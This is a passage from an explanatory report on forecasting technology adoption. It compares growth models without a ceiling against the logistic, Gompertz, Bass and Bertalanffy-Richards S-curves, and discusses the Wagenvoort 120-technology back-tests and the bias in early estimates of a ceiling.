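Comin and Hobijn advise CHAT users studying diffusion to end each series when the technology becomes obsolete, and they suggest three ways to choose the date. One is the invention of the replacement, though poorer countries often adopt an old technology long after its successor exists. Another is the point at which the distribution of use across countries becomes stable. The simplest is the year when use peaks in each country. Ending the series there removes any later decline from the data, so a model fitted to what remains can't be used to estimate when decline begins.

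Some newer work is more favorable to the logistic. Tankwa, Vasquez Bassat and colleagues (2025), in *Technological progress at national level*, examined 27 datasets with good coverage over time and across regions, and judged the logistic a robust and simple way to describe national adoption. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, fitted logistic curves to the newer Historical Adoption of Technologies dataset (HATCH). They began with 5,990 national series and kept 1,750, or 29%, after filtering for quality of fit. A series can be unsuitable for reasons unrelated to the shape of diffusion, so the 71% excluded is not a failure rate for the logistic. But their typical time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, 27.5 years, describes only the series that a logistic fitted well.

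### A curve with no ceiling

When Comin and Mestieri plotted the logarithm of electricity production in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya, the four lines had a similar bend. They looked like one curve that someone had moved sideways and up or down. This is the pattern behind the model that Comin developed with Hobijn and Mestieri, whose simplest version appeared in the first section:

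y = b1 + b2 × t + b3 × ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of use, and t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived in the country.

The country level, b1, moves the whole curve up or down. Two countries can receive a technology in the same year and still differ in b1, because one of them taxes it, makes it hard for new firms to enter the market, or lacks something the technology needs, such as roads for cars. A gap in b1 is a percentage gap in use that stays constant as the technology ages.

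The trend, b2 × t, adds the same percentage growth every year. In the economic model behind the equation, this growth arises because newer versions of a technology are more productive than older ones.

The last term produces fast growth soon after arrival and slower growth later. Comin and Hobijn (2006), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, attribute this pattern to the number of versions available. When a country has only a few types of a machine, one more gives users a much better chance of finding a type that suits their work, but another adds little once there are dozens. The adoption lag appears only in this term, where it determines when the fast growth starts.

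Taking exponentials shows what the equation implies for use itself. If A is the number of years since arrival, use is proportional to

exp(b2 × A) × A^b3

and it grows each year at a rate of b2 + b3/A. Suppose b2 is 0.01 and b3 is 1.5. Growth is then 16% a year at age 10, 4% at age 50 and 2.5% at age 100. It keeps falling towards 1% and never goes below that. Between ages 50 and 100, the trend multiplies use by 1.65 and the logarithmic term multiplies it by 2.83, for a total of about 4.7. Even with no trend at all, use would still almost triple, since a logarithm also rises without limit. A logistic that had reached 99% of its ceiling by age 50 could add only about 1% more.

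Those two curves are easy to tell apart at age 50, because one is growing by 4% a year and the other has almost stopped. It is harder to tell the curve with no ceiling from a logistic fitted to its first fifty years. The logistic below passes exactly through that curve's values at ages 10, 30 and 50.

| Years since arrival | Use with no ceiling (age 50 = 100) | Growth rate | Fitted logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
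| 10 | 6 | 16% | 6 |
| 30 | 38 | 6% | 38 |
| 40 | 65 | 4.8% | 71 |
| 50 | 100 | 4% | 100 |
| 75 | 236 | 3% | 125 |
| 100 | 466 | 2.5% | 127 |

The fitted logistic, with a ceiling of 127, follows the first fifty years fairly closely and then falls behind by a factor of 3.7. Refitting it at age 100 to the values from ages 20, 60 and 100 gives a ceiling of about 620. Steady growth of this kind would therefore look like a growing ceiling to anyone who kept refitting a logistic, which is probably part of what happened with cars and personal computers.

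The equation that Comin and Mestieri estimate also includes a country's output and output per head. Richer countries buy more of most things, but they also pay higher wages, which raise the cost of whatever the technology produces. A fifty-year forecast with this model therefore needs a fifty-year forecast of GDP. The trend in the example is not a forecast for any real technology, because b2 and b3 differ between technologies.

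### How well the curve fits

Comin and Mestieri estimated the model for 25 technologies. They called an adoption lag plausible if it put arrival no more than ten years before the technology's invention. The estimated lags were both plausible and reasonably precise for 67% of technology-country pairs. Most of the implausible estimates came from series that lacked the first years of diffusion. Those years contain the steep part of the curve, which is needed to separate the trend from the logarithmic term.

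For the pairs that passed, the average R-squared was 0.79 after removing the linear trend. R-squared is the fraction of the variation that a model accounts for. Removing the trend makes the test harder, because almost any series that grows over a century will match a rising line quite well. The remaining variation is mainly the bend that the logarithmic term is supposed to explain.

Comparing the 33% of pairs that failed here with the 53% that failed with the logistic is unfair to the logistic. The newer model was tested on 25 technologies with wide coverage and data on the early phases, whereas the logistic was tested on all 115. The logistic failed if it put the start any time before the invention, while the newer model was allowed to put it up to ten years before. The logistic could also fail because its ceiling grew, but the newer model has no ceiling. The R-squared measures fit to the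 same data that produced the estimates, not how well the curve would have forecast the following fifty years.

### Lags and intensity in the newer data

Fink and colleagues extended this work in a 2026 working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They added electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile networks to the older CHAT series. Their estimates were plausible and precise for 57% of 2,233 pairs, a lower share than in the earlier work.

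The average adoption lag was 41 years, close to the 44 years that Comin and Mestieri found in 2013. The two studies share most of their data, however, so neither independently confirms the other. Average lags ranged from 119 years for steam and motor ships to 2 years for 4G networks. Differences between technologies accounted for about 58% of the variation in lags and differences between countries for about 28%, when each was considered alone. A forecaster predicting when a technology will arrive in a country is therefore helped more by knowing the technology than by knowing the country.

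Intensity of use in developing economies averaged about 53% of the level in advanced ones. This gap is in addition to any difference explained by lower incomes, which the model already accounts for. A study that recorded only which countries have the technology would not show it.

Adoption lags have become much shorter. With each later year of invention, the lag falls by about 0.7% in advanced economies and 1.2% in developing ones. These trends summarise two centuries reasonably well, but they are unreliable for forecasting the spread of new inventions because the two fitted lines cross at about 1980. For a technology invented in 2026, they give a lag of roughly ten years in advanced economies and eight in developing ones, and nothing else in the paper suggests that poorer countries will get new technologies first. Among technologies invented after 1990, lags fell faster in the advanced economies,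 though that estimate rests on only twelve observations.

The dates need to be read with care. The paper's abstract gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies after 2000, but its table lists only two inventions from that period, 3G with a lag of 7 years and 4G with a lag of 2. For electric cars, the paper measures from a General Motors prototype in 1973 and finds an average lag of 37 years, which puts their arrival in 2010, the first year of its data on electric cars. The estimate may therefore reflect when record-keeping began as much as when the cars arrived.

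The most optimistic finding on intensity is that the gap between developing and advanced economies closed for 2G, 3G and 4G networks. With 4G, developing economies reached 135% of the advanced level. For technologies invented before 1990, they had fallen further behind with each later invention, in line with what Comin and Mestieri had reported. Fink and colleagues interpret the change as leapfrogging, in which countries skip fixed telephone lines and go straight to mobile networks. But the data for these networks measure how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Coverage cannot exceed 100% of the population, so once rich countries are fully covered, others can only catch up. Use per person has no such limit, and for mobile phones themselves, which Fink and colleagues measure separately, the average developing economy was at about 43% of the advanced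 level.

### When a forecaster needs use and when a share

One objection is that the model without a ceiling describes how much a technology is used, whereas the logistic describes the share of potential users who have adopted it. Cars per head may keep rising because households with one car are buying a second, even if the share of households with a car stopped rising years ago. For air freight or tonnes of steel, it isn't clear what the adoption share would be. The 53% result is therefore weak evidence against a fixed ceiling on household shares, an assumption that can be tested directly against the long records of those shares.

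A logistic curve and a curve with no ceiling can both be correct for the same technology, because they describe different quantities. In Comin and Hobijn's model, individual workers take up each new version of a technology along a nearly logistic path, while total use of the technology grows without a ceiling.

Whether a forecaster needs the share of adopters or total use depends on the decision. A government that wants to know how many homes will still lack an internet connection needs the share, as does a manufacturer counting the households that have yet to buy their first dishwasher. A company deciding how many power stations to build needs total use, as does anyone forecasting fuel consumption, network traffic or a technology's effect on productivity. An electricity company needs both, because it must run a line to each connected home and supply enough power for their total use.

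Without further information, a forecast of use per head cannot replace a forecast of the share of people who have adopted a technology, or vice versa. An average of 60 card payments per person a year could mean that 60% of people make 100 payments each, or that 30% make 200. If a model predicts 300 payments per head in fifty years, the share of people with a card could still be almost anything. The prediction implies only that cardholders will average at least 300 payments each, since the average would be exactly 300 if everyone had a card and higher if some people did not.

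The curve without a ceiling assumes that use grows forever when the trend is positive, which is not obviously a safer assumption about the distant future than the logistic's. Some kinds of use per head must eventually level off, because a person can drive only one car at a time and watch a screen for only so many hours a day. Like the logistic, the curve never turns down when b2 and b3 are positive, so it would have predicted that sailing ships would carry more cargo every decade. The study of 120 technologies by Wagenvoort and colleagues avoids endless growth by keeping a ceiling.

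Intensity of use can still help forecast adoption share. Under the threshold account, a household adopts a technology when its value to the household exceeds its cost, and much of that value depends on how many things the household can do with it. A farm family deciding whether to pay for an electric line would have had a stronger reason to connect once it could run a refrigerator and a milking machine as well as lights. If existing users keep finding new uses, people who have so far refused may soon have reason to adopt, so a forecaster should be slower to treat a pause in the share as its ceiling.

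## Which S-curve best fits and forecasts past technologies?

After choosing a measure of adoption and a ceiling, a forecaster still has to choose a curve from today's share to that ceiling. The logistic is the most familiar. The main alternatives, the Gompertz, Bass and Bertalanffy-Richards curves, also rise to a fixed ceiling but slow down at different points.

### Three rivals to the logistic

The actuary Benjamin Gompertz published his curve in 1825, in a paper on human mortality. In the notation used for the logistic, it is

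S(t) = L × exp(−exp(−k(t − t0)))

On a Gompertz curve, adoption grows fastest in year t0, when it reaches 1/e (about 37%) of the ceiling, L. The proportional growth rate of adoption, S, is k × ln(L/S), which falls by the same percentage every year from the start. On a logistic curve, by contrast, the proportional growth rate is almost constant early on.

Frank Bass's 1969 model separates people who adopt on their own initiative, at a rate p, from people who follow existing adopters, at a rate q:

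dS/dt = (p + q × S/L) × (L − S)

If adoption starts from zero at launch, the solution is

S(t) = L × (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × exp(−(p + q)t))

When q is larger than p, growth peaks when adoption reaches a fraction 1/2 − p/(2q) of the ceiling, which is always below half. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the peak comes at 46% of the ceiling, about six years after launch. When p is larger than q, adoption is fastest at launch and the curve has no S-shape. When p is tiny, the curve is almost a logistic with k = q.

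The Bertalanffy-Richards curve came from biologists studying the growth of animals and plants. It adds an exponent, β, to the logistic equation:

dS/dt = k × S × (1 − (S/L)^β)

S(t) = L / (1 + exp(−βk(t − t0)))^(1/β)

Growth is fastest when adoption reaches (1 + β)^(−1/β) of its ceiling. When β = 1, the curve is the logistic and growth peaks at 50% of the ceiling. The peak falls to about 46% when β = 2/3 and rises above 50% when β is greater than 1. The curve approaches the Gompertz as β approaches zero, provided that k rises to keep βk constant. The parameter t0 marks the year of fastest growth only when β = 1.

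As all four curves approach the ceiling, the remaining gap shrinks by a nearly constant percentage each year. The table compares three of them, each taking thirty years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

| Years after reaching 10% of the ceiling | Logistic | Bertalanffy-Richards, β = 2/3 | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 32% | 36% | 44% |
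| 20 | 68% | 70% | 74% |
| 30 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 40 | 97.5% | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| 50 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% |

The Gompertz curve approaches the ceiling most slowly, but by year 50 the three curves are less than a percentage point apart. They differ much more at the start. At 1% of the ceiling, adoption grows by about 15% a year on the logistic curve, 19% on the Bertalanffy-Richards and 47% on the Gompertz. At half the ceiling, it grows by about 7% a year on all three.

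A forecaster usually knows the current share and its growth rate, not how long the whole rise will take. Suppose adoption has reached 10% of a known ceiling and is growing by 15% a year. Twenty years later, it would be at 76% of the ceiling on a logistic curve, 69% on a Bertalanffy-Richards curve and 53% on a Gompertz curve. It would reach 90% after 26 years on the logistic and 47 on the Gompertz, so the choice of curve can shift the forecast completion date by two decades even when the ceiling is the same.

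### Earlier comparisons

Forecasters long chose between these curves mainly by how well they fitted completed histories. The logistic and the Gompertz became the two most common S-curves in technology forecasting, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods that extend past trends. The Gompertz did better in most states in Dixon's reanalysis of hybrid corn, but in later comparisons the better curve varied with the technology, the period and the field.

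Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, sorted a much longer list of curves into symmetric, asymmetric and flexible types, based on their behaviour around the point of fastest growth. In tests on simulated data, they found it easier to identify the right type than the single best curve, and they proposed combining the forecasts of several plausible curves. Wagenvoort similarly concludes from their work that a curve's symmetry matters more than its exact formula.

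Combining forecasts works when the curves' errors partly cancel. In the table, the logistic gives 32% in year 10 and the Gompertz gives 44%. Their average of 38% is close to the 36% on the Bertalanffy-Richards curve. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the curves share. If every curve has too low a ceiling, as the 50% forecast for dishwashers did, the combined forecast will also be too low.

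By the early 2000s, forecasting researchers had broadly concluded that no single diffusion model was best for every process and that simple models tended to forecast better than complex ones. An extra parameter such as β improves a forecast only if its value can be estimated well enough from early data or from other technologies.

### 120 technologies on one curve

In August 2026, Wagenvoort and colleagues published a much larger comparison that takes the value of β from other technologies. The detailed figures come from the version in Wagenvoort's thesis. Its range for solar power in 2050 differs somewhat from the one in the August paper, so other numbers may also have changed a little.

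The study started with 1,362 series from CHAT, HATCH and other collections. Wagenvoort removed the years in which a technology was in decline, about 11% of all observations, and then applied several requirements.

| Requirement | Series removed | Series left |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten observations | 404 | 958 |
| Highest value above 80% of the estimated ceiling | 290 | 668 |
| At least five observations below 35% of the ceiling | 211 | 457 |
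| One series per technology | 302 | 155 |
| Checks for data quality and signs of levelling off | 34 | 121 |
| No near-duplicate of another series | 1 | 120 |

Only 42 of the 120 series are shares, and the rest are quantities such as tonnes of cement or kilometres of railway track. Wagenvoort found no significant difference between the two groups in growth rates or curve fit, which is some reason to apply the results to adoption shares. However, only four of the series are household technologies, for which adoption share is easiest to define.

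The 120 series are also not all independent. The list has three entries for hybrid corn, three for ammonia synthesis and several for the tonnage or number of ships. The last requirement was only that no two series have residuals (the parts that the curve leaves unexplained) with a correlation above 0.95, so related series could easily pass.

To compare shapes, Wagenvoort fits a Bertalanffy-Richards curve with β = 2/3 to each series, which gives each technology its own ceiling, growth rate and timing. Dividing every observation by the ceiling puts all the series on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the calendar year with k(t − t0) then lines them up in time and removes the differences in speed. A technology with k = 0.4 rises from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about 15 years and one with k = 0.1 takes about 59, but after rescaling both should follow the same path. As with the logistic, a transform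 turns that path into a straight line:

−(1/β) × ln((L/S)^β − 1) = k(t − t0)

With β = 1, this is the Fisher-Pry transform.

After this rescaling, the single curve explains 93% of the variance across the 120 technologies, which range from medieval monasteries to mobile phones. The method makes a high figure likely, because all the series had already passed a test for an S-shape, and the rescaling then matches their heights, speeds and dates using three numbers estimated from each technology's complete history. The figure is also little evidence for the Bertalanffy-Richards curve in particular. When Wagenvoort fits each type of curve to the 120 series, the median R-squared, adjusted for the number of parameters, is 0.91 for the Gompertz and only slightly higher for the others.

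Growth rates vary widely. The smallest is about 0.04, which implies almost 150 years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Outside information and communication technology, the median is 0.21, or about 28 years. Greene and colleagues' typical time is very close, though the two studies share some data.

Newer technologies in the set grew faster, with k about 1% higher for each later year of first observation. Wagenvoort cautions that selection may explain part of this trend. The set can include a technology from 1890 that took eighty years to mature, but not an equally slow one from 1990, because it hasn't had time to mature. A forecaster who extended the trend to new inventions would be assuming that no slow recent technologies are missing from the set.

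### Where the value of two-thirds comes from

The evidence for β = 2/3 is weaker than the evidence that the curves are similar. When Wagenvoort estimates β separately for each technology, the median is 1.28 and just over half of the values are above 1. Growth in those cases peaks after the halfway point, whereas β = 2/3 implies a peak before it. A few very large estimates pull the mean up to 11.6.

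Such scattered estimates could still come from technologies that all have the same β, because most series are short and noisy. To test this, Wagenvoort generates artificial histories with a single true β and estimates β separately for each one. With a true value of 2/3, the estimates have a median of 0.72 but a mean of 8.6, so noise alone can produce very large values.

Which true value gives a spread most like the real one depends on the test. Across all the estimates, 1.28 is the closest match among the values reported, and a standard statistical test rejects 2/3. Without estimates above 2.41, the comparison favours 2/3 and rejects 1.28. A comparison of growth rates at different stages of adoption favours about 0.35. Wagenvoort calls 2/3 a pragmatic compromise and supports it with back-tests, in which 1/3 and 1.5 did significantly worse but 0.5 and 1 did almost as well.

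In these results, one moderate value of β works about as well as any value the data can identify for each technology. This doesn't establish that technology adoption is asymmetric in general, since β = 1 is the logistic. Estimating β separately for each technology made the forecast ranges less reliable, which is a good practical reason to use one fixed value. But the same result could occur if the true values differ between technologies and the records are too short to estimate them accurately.

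### Forecasting from 5% of the ceiling

In the back-tests, Wagenvoort uses each series only up to 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its eventual ceiling and forecasts the rest. The early part must contain at least five observations, so 68 technologies qualify for forecasts from 5% and all 120 for forecasts from 50%.

Each forecast begins with a prior for the ceiling, growth rate, timing and noise, which is updated with the early observations. Simulating many paths from the updated values gives a distribution of outcomes for each future year, and its median is the point forecast. The error is the absolute value of ln(forecast/actual), so a forecast of twice the actual level counts the same as a forecast of half of it. Wagenvoort then takes the median error across technologies so that a few very large errors don't dominate the result.

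The Bertalanffy-Richards forecasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even though some extended a hundred years ahead. Forecasts made later had substantially smaller errors. Wagenvoort estimates that even a forecaster who knew a technology's true ceiling, growth rate and timing would be off by about 28% at the 5% level because of random variation.

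A forecast accurate to within a factor of two is useful for planning an energy system, where forecasts can differ tenfold, but that is a wide margin for an adoption share. A forecast of 40% of households would be within a factor of two if the outcome were anywhere from 20% to 80%. Because this is a median error, the forecasts for up to half of the technologies could have been off by more.

The logistic had a higher median error than the Bertalanffy-Richards curve at every horizon in the forecasts from 5%. But Wagenvoort describes the Bertalanffy-Richards ranges as only marginally better than the logistic's, and a logistic was among the alternatives that did almost as well in the tests of β. A forecaster who already has a good logistic model would gain something by switching, but probably less than by improving the estimate of the ceiling.

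The Gompertz did somewhat better than the others at short horizons and much worse once the target lay beyond half the ceiling. Its long-range forecasts were systematically too low. This may be because a Gompertz curve slows down much sooner from the same share and growth rate, as the earlier example showed. Wagenvoort found no significant change in growth rate during the first 10% of the rise in 89% of 131 series (the 120 plus 11 energy series). Many of these early records are short, so the test would have missed some real slowdowns, but a curve that requires one in every series is still less likely to fit.

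The Bass model also performed poorly, perhaps partly because its parameter p depends on the first adopters, whom many historical series miss. The result is not evidence against imitation or independent adoption as causes of diffusion, and Wagenvoort does not treat it as such.

Forecasts made at 5% of a technology's ceiling were less accurate for the point at which it reached about 60% of the ceiling than for the ceiling itself. This hump in the errors remains unexplained. It does not appear in artificial data that follow the Bertalanffy-Richards model exactly, so it reflects something about real technologies that the model leaves out. When Wagenvoort measures the horizon in years instead of percentages of the ceiling, the hump becomes a plateau.

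### Forecast ranges that were too narrow

A forecast with a wide range can be useful if the range is well calibrated. A 90% prediction interval should contain the outcome nine times in ten, and more generally a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution. Wagenvoort checked this by finding where each outcome fell in the model's forecast distribution for it.

The Gompertz ranges were far too narrow. The Bertalanffy-Richards ranges were mostly acceptable but too narrow at the top, so technologies exceeded the upper end more often than the forecasts implied. Wagenvoort corrected this by widening the distribution without moving its median. Forecasts for artificial data that match the model need almost no widening, so the correction makes up for a real mismatch between the model and the historical record.

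The amount of widening for the Bertalanffy-Richards curve comes from the same 120 technologies. Leaving out any one of them barely changes it, and a less strictly filtered set of 154 technologies gives a similar amount. The logistic needed more widening, and the amount varied considerably between the two sets. The stability of the Bertalanffy-Richards correction is perhaps the better argument for that curve, because a forecaster wants a correction that will also hold for the next technology.

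These tests are still not pure back-tests, because they gave the model some information that a forecaster at the time would not have had. Wagenvoort acknowledges that the value of β, the year-to-year correlation of the noise, the priors and the widening all draw on complete histories. A forecaster in 1930 could not have used the speeds of technologies that matured in 1990. The advantage is probably small, because each value comes from the whole set, so no single technology has much influence on its own forecast.

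A larger advantage comes from the starting points, because only the completed series shows when a technology was at 5% of its ceiling. A forecaster who sees a product in 4% of homes doesn't know whether that is 5% of an eventual 80% or all of an eventual 4%, and early estimates of the ceiling tend to be too low. The model does not use the true percentage to make its forecasts, so the individual forecasts are fair. But the published accuracy "from 5%" is an average over cases that a forecaster cannot identify at the time.

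### Why a pool of logistic curves can look like a Gompertz

The same research project earlier favoured the Gompertz curve. Farmer, one of the study's co-authors, presented a version with 47 technologies in a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute. The abstract already describes the shapes of their adoption curves as remarkably universal, and the Gompertz explained more than half of the variance in adoption at the point of fastest growth. After adding more technologies and back-tests, the group came to regard the Gompertz as strongly biased.

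Averaging growth rates across technologies may explain why the Gompertz curve can look right at first. If four technologies follow logistic curves starting at 1% of their ceilings, with growth rates k of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, their average growth rate is about 19% in year 0, 7% in year 20, 2.9% in year 40, 1.5% in year 60 and 0.9% in year 80. From year 40 on, the average falls by 40% to 50% every twenty years, much like the steady decline in a Gompertz curve's growth rate. Yet each technology keeps at least 90% of its initial growth rate until it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. The average declines gradually because the fast technologies approach their ceilings first, while the slow ones are still growing decades later.

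Wagenvoort demonstrated the effect with 120 artificial Bertalanffy-Richards series that had different speeds and starting dates. Pooling their growth rates produced a pattern very like a Gompertz curve, although none of the series followed one. Noise adds to the effect when a researcher averages the logarithms of growth rates, because the logarithm of a rate near zero is a large negative number and pulls the average down.

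The same thing can happen within a single national series, which combines regions and groups that adopt at different speeds. Some of the asymmetry Dixon found in hybrid corn may have come from adding early and late districts together within each state. An asymmetric national curve then describes the nation fairly, but it doesn't show that adoption slows down that way in any one place.

The later result may still be right despite the reversal over the Gompertz, since the newer study has better tests and more than twice as many technologies. But its finding that rescaled histories look alike seems more reliable than its choice of curve, because only the former held when the dataset changed.

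### Technologies that never levelled off

All of these results apply to technologies that had already levelled off, or nearly so. Besides applying the 80% requirement, Wagenvoort removed series that showed no visible bend towards a ceiling, including high-speed rail, satellite launches and lithium-ion batteries. This is a sensible way to test forecasts, because a forecast cannot be scored until the outcome is known, but it means that the study cannot be used to estimate how often technologies reach a ceiling. Wagenvoort likewise writes that "S-curve diffusion is therefore an assumption of our model".

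The 290 series that failed the 80% requirement could include both young technologies that will level off later and others that will keep growing as long as they are recorded. The data so far cannot distinguish the two groups. Even for the 120 technologies that passed, the ceiling is only an estimate. The dishwasher series, for example, ends in 2011, but US household surveys suggest that ownership was still rising after that.

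A technology with a low ceiling can still qualify. A device that settled in 3% of homes for thirty years would count as mature, because the maturity requirement is relative to each technology's own ceiling. The study tends to miss products that disappeared before anyone had recorded ten observations.

The data also leave out declines. The series for sailing ships stops in 1889 and the one for cigarette consumption per person in the United States stops in 1967, so no forecast is tested against the steep falls that followed. This omission can make a fifty-year prediction interval much less reliable than it appears. Suppose a 90% interval contains the outcome 90% of the time for technologies that never decline, and a new technology has a 30% chance of losing most of its users to a substitute within fifty years. If that loss would put its share below the interval, the interval has only a 63%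 chance of containing the outcome.

Wagenvoort ran many checks on the data selection. Requiring eight or twelve observations instead of ten gave similar results, as did setting the saturation requirement at 70% or 90%. Accuracy also changed little with the set of 154 technologies, which restored most of those that had failed the checks for data quality and levelling off. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on one arbitrary threshold or a few awkward series. The checks cannot correct for selection, because every version of the data consists of technologies that had come close to an estimated ceiling.

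Wagenvoort argues that the reported accuracy is a lower bound, because data with fewer measurement errors should allow better forecasts, but concedes that forecasts could be worse for technologies outside the set because of how the set was selected. The second effect seems more important for a young technology. Better records of steel production would do little to help a forecaster who doesn't know whether a product will survive.

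### A regularity or a law?

Wagenvoort and colleagues describe the shape of technology S-curves as "remarkably universal" and present their method as a way to forecast any technology that follows one. Tankwa argues that S-curves are empirical regularities, not laws, and sees the main danger in how people interpret them. A careless reader can come to see a noisy and politically contested process as inevitable.

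The two positions conflict less than the word "universal" suggests. Wagenvoort and colleagues make their claim only for technologies that follow an S-curve, and the thesis version does not settle why technologies do so. Tankwa accepts that S-curves are useful benchmarks and disciplined summaries. The two sides disagree mostly about what a forecaster can conclude about a young technology. If the S-curve were a law, growth would have to continue along it, whereas a regularity gives a starting estimate that the forecaster should revise for anything unusual about the technology.

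Tankwa groups the common errors under six headings: level, stage, object, purpose, interpretation and horizon. Stage matters most for the back-tests. Curve fits are especially likely to be overconfident for technologies in their formative phase, before growth has become regular. The 120-technology study has the least information about that phase, with only 68 of its series having at least five observations below 5% of the ceiling. Wagenvoort notes that the prior matters more than the data for forecasts from the first 1%.

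Some recent evidence also suggests that the shape is less regular within countries. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) found that the growth of national wind and solar power departs from ideal S-curves. After an erratic formative phase, growth takes off and accelerates briefly, until the technology supplies only about 3% of electricity. A Bertalanffy-Richards curve with β = 2/3 accelerates until 46% of the ceiling, so it is consistent with the 3% figure only if national ceilings are below about 7% of electricity.

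Scale may partly explain the difference. When several series described the same technology, Wagenvoort's scoring system favored global ones, and a world total is smoother than its parts because countries take off at different times. That smoothness helps in forecasting the world total. Anyone forecasting the share of households or firms in one country should expect a bumpier path, and should probably use a wider range than one based on global data.

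## How early can the ceiling be estimated?

A forecaster who has picked a curve can try to estimate its ceiling from the technology's past adoption data. The estimate is usually poor until growth has clearly slowed, which happens around the midpoint of a logistic curve. Fits to earlier data often underestimate the ceiling, but the size and even the direction of the error depend on the true shape of the curve and on the fitting method.

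### Why early data contain little information about the ceiling

The proportional growth rate of a logistic curve, k × (1 − S/L), stays close to k while the share S is a small fraction of the ceiling L, so the early part of the curve is almost an exponential:

S(t) ≈ L × exp(−k × t0) × exp(kt)

Early data can determine the growth rate k and the product L × exp(−k × t0), but they can hardly separate the ceiling L from the midpoint t0. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint ln(2)/k years later leaves the product unchanged. With k = 0.3, a technology heading for 80% of homes has almost the same early record as one heading for 40% with a midpoint 2.3 years earlier.

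The ceiling slows growth slightly from the start. When adoption reaches 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen from 0.30 to 0.285. The latest observation is about 5% lower than it would be under pure exponential growth, and the observation from five years earlier is about 1% lower. If each observation is typically off by 10%, a growth rate calculated from two neighbouring years has a typical error of about 0.14, more than nine times the slowdown of 0.015.

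Perfect data would solve this problem only if adoption followed a logistic curve. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) describe a curve that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and then slows. On such a curve, a technology heading for 40% and one heading for 80% would have identical records until adoption reached 20%. Something similar could happen if the first adopters behave differently from the majority, because early data come only from the first group. Fitting a logistic would still produce a definite ceiling, but that number would come from the assumed formula.

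Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (*Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, 2026) tested a close relative of the logistic on simulated epidemics, where the ceiling is the final number of cases. The ceiling was the least certain of the three numbers they estimated, and data from before the peak in new cases did little to narrow it down. With noisier data, the uncertainty could even increase as growth began to slow, before dropping sharply once the data extended past the peak. The equivalent for a technology is the peak in new adopters, so ten more years of data may help very little if they all come before it.

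In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Modis ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data to produce look-up tables for the uncertainty of each estimate. Modis's rule of thumb applies only when the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%.

Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet (2026) estimated the ceiling for home solar power in Catalonia after the rate of installation had peaked. In *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics*, they fitted a logistic curve to installations from June 2016 to May 2024. The fitted curve has its midpoint in January 2023 and a ceiling of 118,600 installations, with a standard error of only about 1,200. This ceiling is 15% above the current total of 102,858 residential installations. They report 6% because they compare it with a total that includes businesses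 and other non-residential sites.

The small standard error applies only if the ceiling stays constant, but new subsidies or higher electricity prices could raise the ceiling. Data from after the peak can therefore give a good estimate of where the present wave of adoption will end, but adoption in fifty years may be at a different level.

### Estimates that drift as data accumulate

Ceiling estimates for real products tend to rise with each new year of data. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations, then refitted it with later observations added. When observed adoption was 10% higher, the estimated ceiling was about 5% higher, the imitation rate q about 10% lower, and the rate of independent adoption p about 15% higher. If the estimated ceiling kept rising at this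 rate, it would be about 43% higher by the time adoption doubled. In many published studies, the estimated ceiling is close to the number of adopters in the last year of data.

A ceiling that really was rising, because of population growth or falling prices, would cause the same drift. Van den Bulte and Lilien therefore simulated adoption with a fixed ceiling and found drift of about the same size. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and q 30% too high. The bias depended on the noise, the number of observations and how much of the curve was still to come. So fitting alone can produce drift this large, though population growth and other changes may still have contributed in the twelve real cases.

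When Van den Bulte and Lilien made the model more flexible by adding parameters, its estimates for six innovations drifted more. They attribute the drift to ill-conditioning, meaning that the data contain too little information for the number of parameters, a shortage that extra parameters make worse.

Estimated ceilings can also fall as data accumulate. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that this happened when adoption had a longer late tail than the Bass model allows. The estimates rose when the skew was in the opposite direction, and also when the Bass model was exactly right. A forecaster who raises every early estimate is therefore making an assumption about the shape of the rest of the curve.

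### How large is the bias?

Wagenvoort used simulations to measure the bias for logistic curves in an earlier chapter of the thesis that contains the 120-technology study. Each simulation generated 50 yearly observations with k = 0.3 and noise of 0.1 on the Fisher-Pry scale, which moves an early observation by about 10%. The observations stopped at a chosen fraction of the true ceiling, and Wagenvoort ran 10,000 simulations for each fraction.

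Two methods were then used to estimate the ceiling. Fisher-Pry regression is a computer version of Griliches's graph-paper method. It tries many ceilings and keeps the one that leaves the smallest squared errors around a straight line. Ordinary nonlinear least squares fits the curve to adoption in its original units, so the largest and most recent observations dominate the fit. The table gives the results for data that stop at 5% of the ceiling and shows what they would mean for a technology whose true ceiling is 80% of households. The last row uses a correction explained below.

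| Method | Median estimate, as a fraction of the true ceiling | Middle half of estimates | Median if the true ceiling is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-Pry regression | 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.55 | 32% |
| Nonlinear least squares | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 | 56% |
| Fisher-Pry regression, corrected | about 1 | 0.6 to 1.25 | about 80% |

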